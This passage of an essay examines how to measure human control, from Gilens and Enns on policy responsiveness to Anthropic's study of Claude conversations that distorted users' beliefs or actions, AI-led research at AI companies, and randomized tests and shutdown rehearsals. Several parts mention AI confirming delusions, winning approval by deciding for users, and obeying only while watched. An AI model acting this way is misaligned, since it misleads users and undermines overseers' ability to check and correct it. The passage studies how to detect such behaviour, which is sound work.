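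Proposals that only the poor favoured succeeded 18.6 percent of the time, the lowest rate for any combination of income groups, according to the Center for Political Studies' description of Wlezien's analysis.

Peter Enns raised a different objection to Gilens's conclusion in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. He argued that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent, even on issues where the two groups' support differs. For example, suppose 80 percent of the middle and 65 percent of the affluent support one proposal, while 30 percent of the middle and 45 percent of the affluent support another. The groups are 15 points apart on each proposal, but both prefer the first, so a government that listened to either group would adopt it.

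Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, responded that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this comparison used only 5.1 percent of the data. He estimated that if the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, about 20 outcomes would have been different between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1 percent of all the proposals. This is a fair answer about how often the middle got the policies it wanted, but Gilens's complaint was about influence, and the small number of different outcomes doesn't settle who had it.

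### How a method can hide influence

Enns went further in 2026 and argued that these data can't answer the question. He mainly criticized another analysis by Gilens, which included only policies on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. This seems a sensible way to find out whose wishes count. Gilens found that support among people at the 10th income percentile had almost no relationship with whether a policy was adopted (a coefficient of 0.02), while support among those at the 90th had a clear one (0.46).

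Enns split the policies into those the affluent liked more than the poor did and those they liked less. In each group, policies with more support among the poor were more likely to be adopted. The relationship disappeared only when he combined the groups, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

The figures below are made up to illustrate how this works. Each is the chance that the government adopts a policy, and the policies with 50 percent support are split equally between the two kinds.

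| Support among the poor | Policies the affluent like more | Policies the affluent like less | All policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | (none) | 40% |
| 50% | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| 80% | (none) | 40% | 40% |

Within each kind of policy, 30 more points of support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 15 points. When all the policies are combined, the chance is 40 percent regardless of their level of support among the poor, so a researcher who looked only at the last column would conclude that the government ignored the poor.

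Enns then simulated a country in which the poor and the affluent had exactly equal influence, and analysed it with Gilens's method. The results were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to what Gilens had found in the real United States. When Enns corrected for the paradox in the real data, the figures became 0.33 and 0.31.

Enns shows that we can't conclude from this that the poor have as much influence as the affluent. He simulated one country in which only the affluent had any influence and another in which only the poor did. In both simulations, even the corrected method gave each group a coefficient of about 0.3, because their preferences were still so similar. He also argues that the model in Gilens and Page's 2014 paper depends too heavily on their estimate of survey error, which he thinks is almost certainly too high.

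Enns is willing to use the data only to compare the public, treated as one group, with organised interests. Public support predicts adoption at least as well as business groups' support does (3.11 against 2.37, a difference that could be chance). Of these results, this one comes closest to measuring collective control, and it is mildly encouraging. But it is a correlation, and some other cause could be moving both opinion and policy.

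Anyone who tried to measure human influence over AI this way would have the same problem, because there are fewer disagreements to study when the AI is better at pleasing people.

### Who makes up the user's mind?

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI affects people's control over their own beliefs and choices. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, the company's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

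Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above a forest they care about, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

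A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the study mostly measures potential. For example, a conversation has the potential to distort a user's view of reality if the AI endorses a doubtful belief, and that potential is severe if the AI confirms a delusion or makes information up. The other two kinds of potential arise when users hand moral judgments to the AI, or let it make decisions and take actions that depend on their values. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

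Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgments and severe potential for distorting actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about personal matters. It appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health and wellness, but in less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

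Sharma and colleagues found signs that harm had actually happened in a few conversations. Users' beliefs appeared to have been distorted in 0.048 percent of conversations and their actions in 0.018 percent, which would be about 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it. The study found no case in which the AI had demonstrably distorted someone's value judgments, but it could detect one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation.

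Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in a different set of conversations, on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential appeared to become more common, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

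Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. This is a rare measurement of users being more satisfied where they risked losing authorship of their decisions. Someone who asks an AI what to say to an ex-partner and gets a finished message, for example, may be delighted but have less part in the decision. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer or a preference that users would later regret. A company that trained its AI to win such ratings could therefore train it to make more decisions for people.

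The rates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is an easy test to pass on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe conversations. Small errors also matter a great deal because severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent. The first screening also missed roughly a tenth of the conversations that mattered, which lowers the measured rates.

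The definition also leaves out part of what authorship means. Sharma and colleagues say that the definition concerns outcomes for a person, not the person's capacities, and that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. The stewards that never ask would therefore not count as disempowering anyone, because they act on each household's real values and so distort nobody's actions, even though the household has decided nothing for years. The study can find people whose choices went wrong because an AI made them, but it would miss people who had stopped choosing and were well served.

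Sharma and colleagues use an argument about competition to connect their findings to society as a whole. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams are more efficient but their work expresses values that the people in them don't really hold, important economic and cultural work could gradually move away from human values. This may be right, but the study doesn't measure it. Its 1.5 million conversations were between consumers and a chatbot, and it doesn't follow anyone's choices into a company or an election. Low rates wouldn't be very reassuring either, because the hundred households ruined their lake without any of them being deceived.

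### Who directs the research at an AI company?

AI companies use their own systems more heavily than almost anyone, so they are a useful place to look for cases where people keep one kind of control while losing another. The figures below all come from the companies themselves.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the company noted that it had used its own models to rate who was leading.

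The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its influence, since a typist may type every word of a letter without deciding anything in it. But the amount of code affects whether people can still check it. An engineer who has eight hours a day to review changes can spend half an hour on each of 16 changes, but only three minutes on each of 160. With 160, the engineer can still reject any change, but is much less able to find the one that should be rejected.

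Leading research is closer to authorship, because whoever leads it chooses what to try next. If Anthropic's rating is accurate, its staff have given up some of that role in about a quarter of the work. They may still choose the questions and be able to stop any project, but the figure doesn't measure either.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also made a claim about steering, that "people still set our research priorities". That claim and everything Anthropic reported could both be true of a single company, because people could set every priority while AI wrote all the code and led most of the projects.

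OpenAI's statement also concerns control by some humans, since its own staff set its priorities. The statement doesn't describe how they choose those priorities. If managers choose between research plans that an AI has written and ranked, they formally set the priorities, but the AI may have determined most of the result. Both companies have commercial reasons to describe their systems as highly capable and their staff as firmly in charge, so outside evidence would be valuable.

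A company could produce some of that evidence fairly cheaply. Before each important decision, it could record what the AI recommends and what the staff would choose without seeing the recommendation. If the two agreed 90 percent of the time, a thousand decisions would produce a hundred disagreements, and an auditor could look at what the company did in those cases. If staff never overruled the AI, they might have good reasons, since the AI might usually be right, but the company would find it harder to show that people were setting its direction.

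### Testing control by changing what people ask for

Records of disagreements still don't show why people and AI disagreed, or whether something else decided the outcome. The lake test avoided these problems by changing what the households wanted and checking whether the fish stock changed accordingly.

The households could run a real version by drawing one of five targets at random each year, from 8,000 to 12,000 fish, and telling the AI to meet it. An AI with its own fixed goal of 10,000 would match the target one year in five on average, and would match three in a row less than 1 percent of the time. The households would have to accept whatever target they drew, and the AI would have to be unaware of the test, since it might obey only while someone was checking.

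Shutdown rehearsals test a different part of counterfactual control, whether people can stop a system and manage without it. A company needs to run many rehearsals to learn much. If shutdowns fail 10 percent of the time, twenty rehearsals would still all succeed about 12 percent of the time. Staff also tend to be ready for rehearsals, so the results probably overstate how well people would cope with a surprise. Hiding a deliberate fault in the AI's work and timing how long people take to notice it would test detection, which a planned shutdown skips.

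Collective control is harder to test because people's views have to shape the group's decision, and the decision has to shape what happens. Drawing lots on the lake tests only whether the decision shapes what happens, since nobody's views determine the target. To test whether views shape the decision, the households could split at random into several meetings and consider the same question, with each chair taking the votes in a different order. If the decisions varied with the order, the chairs would have more influence than the members.

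A close referendum is similar to choosing a law by lottery, because small accidents such as the weather may decide whether a proposal gets 50.1 or 49.9 percent of the vote. Proposals that narrowly win should therefore resemble those that narrowly lose in most other respects. If governments carried out 90 percent of the narrow winners within four years, and 10 percent of the narrow losers anyway, the vote itself would account for a difference of about 80 percentage points.

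Social scientists already use this method to study close elections. But nobody appears to have used it to track whether public decisions lose their effect as AI takes over government work, or to have fully tested collective control over AI. The studies of US policy and of Claude's users both observe what happened without varying what people asked for. The ozone treaty comes closer to a test, but it is a single case and did not involve AI.

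A government could start collecting the referendum figures now, while officials still do most of its work. If the difference that a vote makes fell from 80 points to 40 in later years, people would have lost a good deal of collective control, and they might not notice if they liked the policies.
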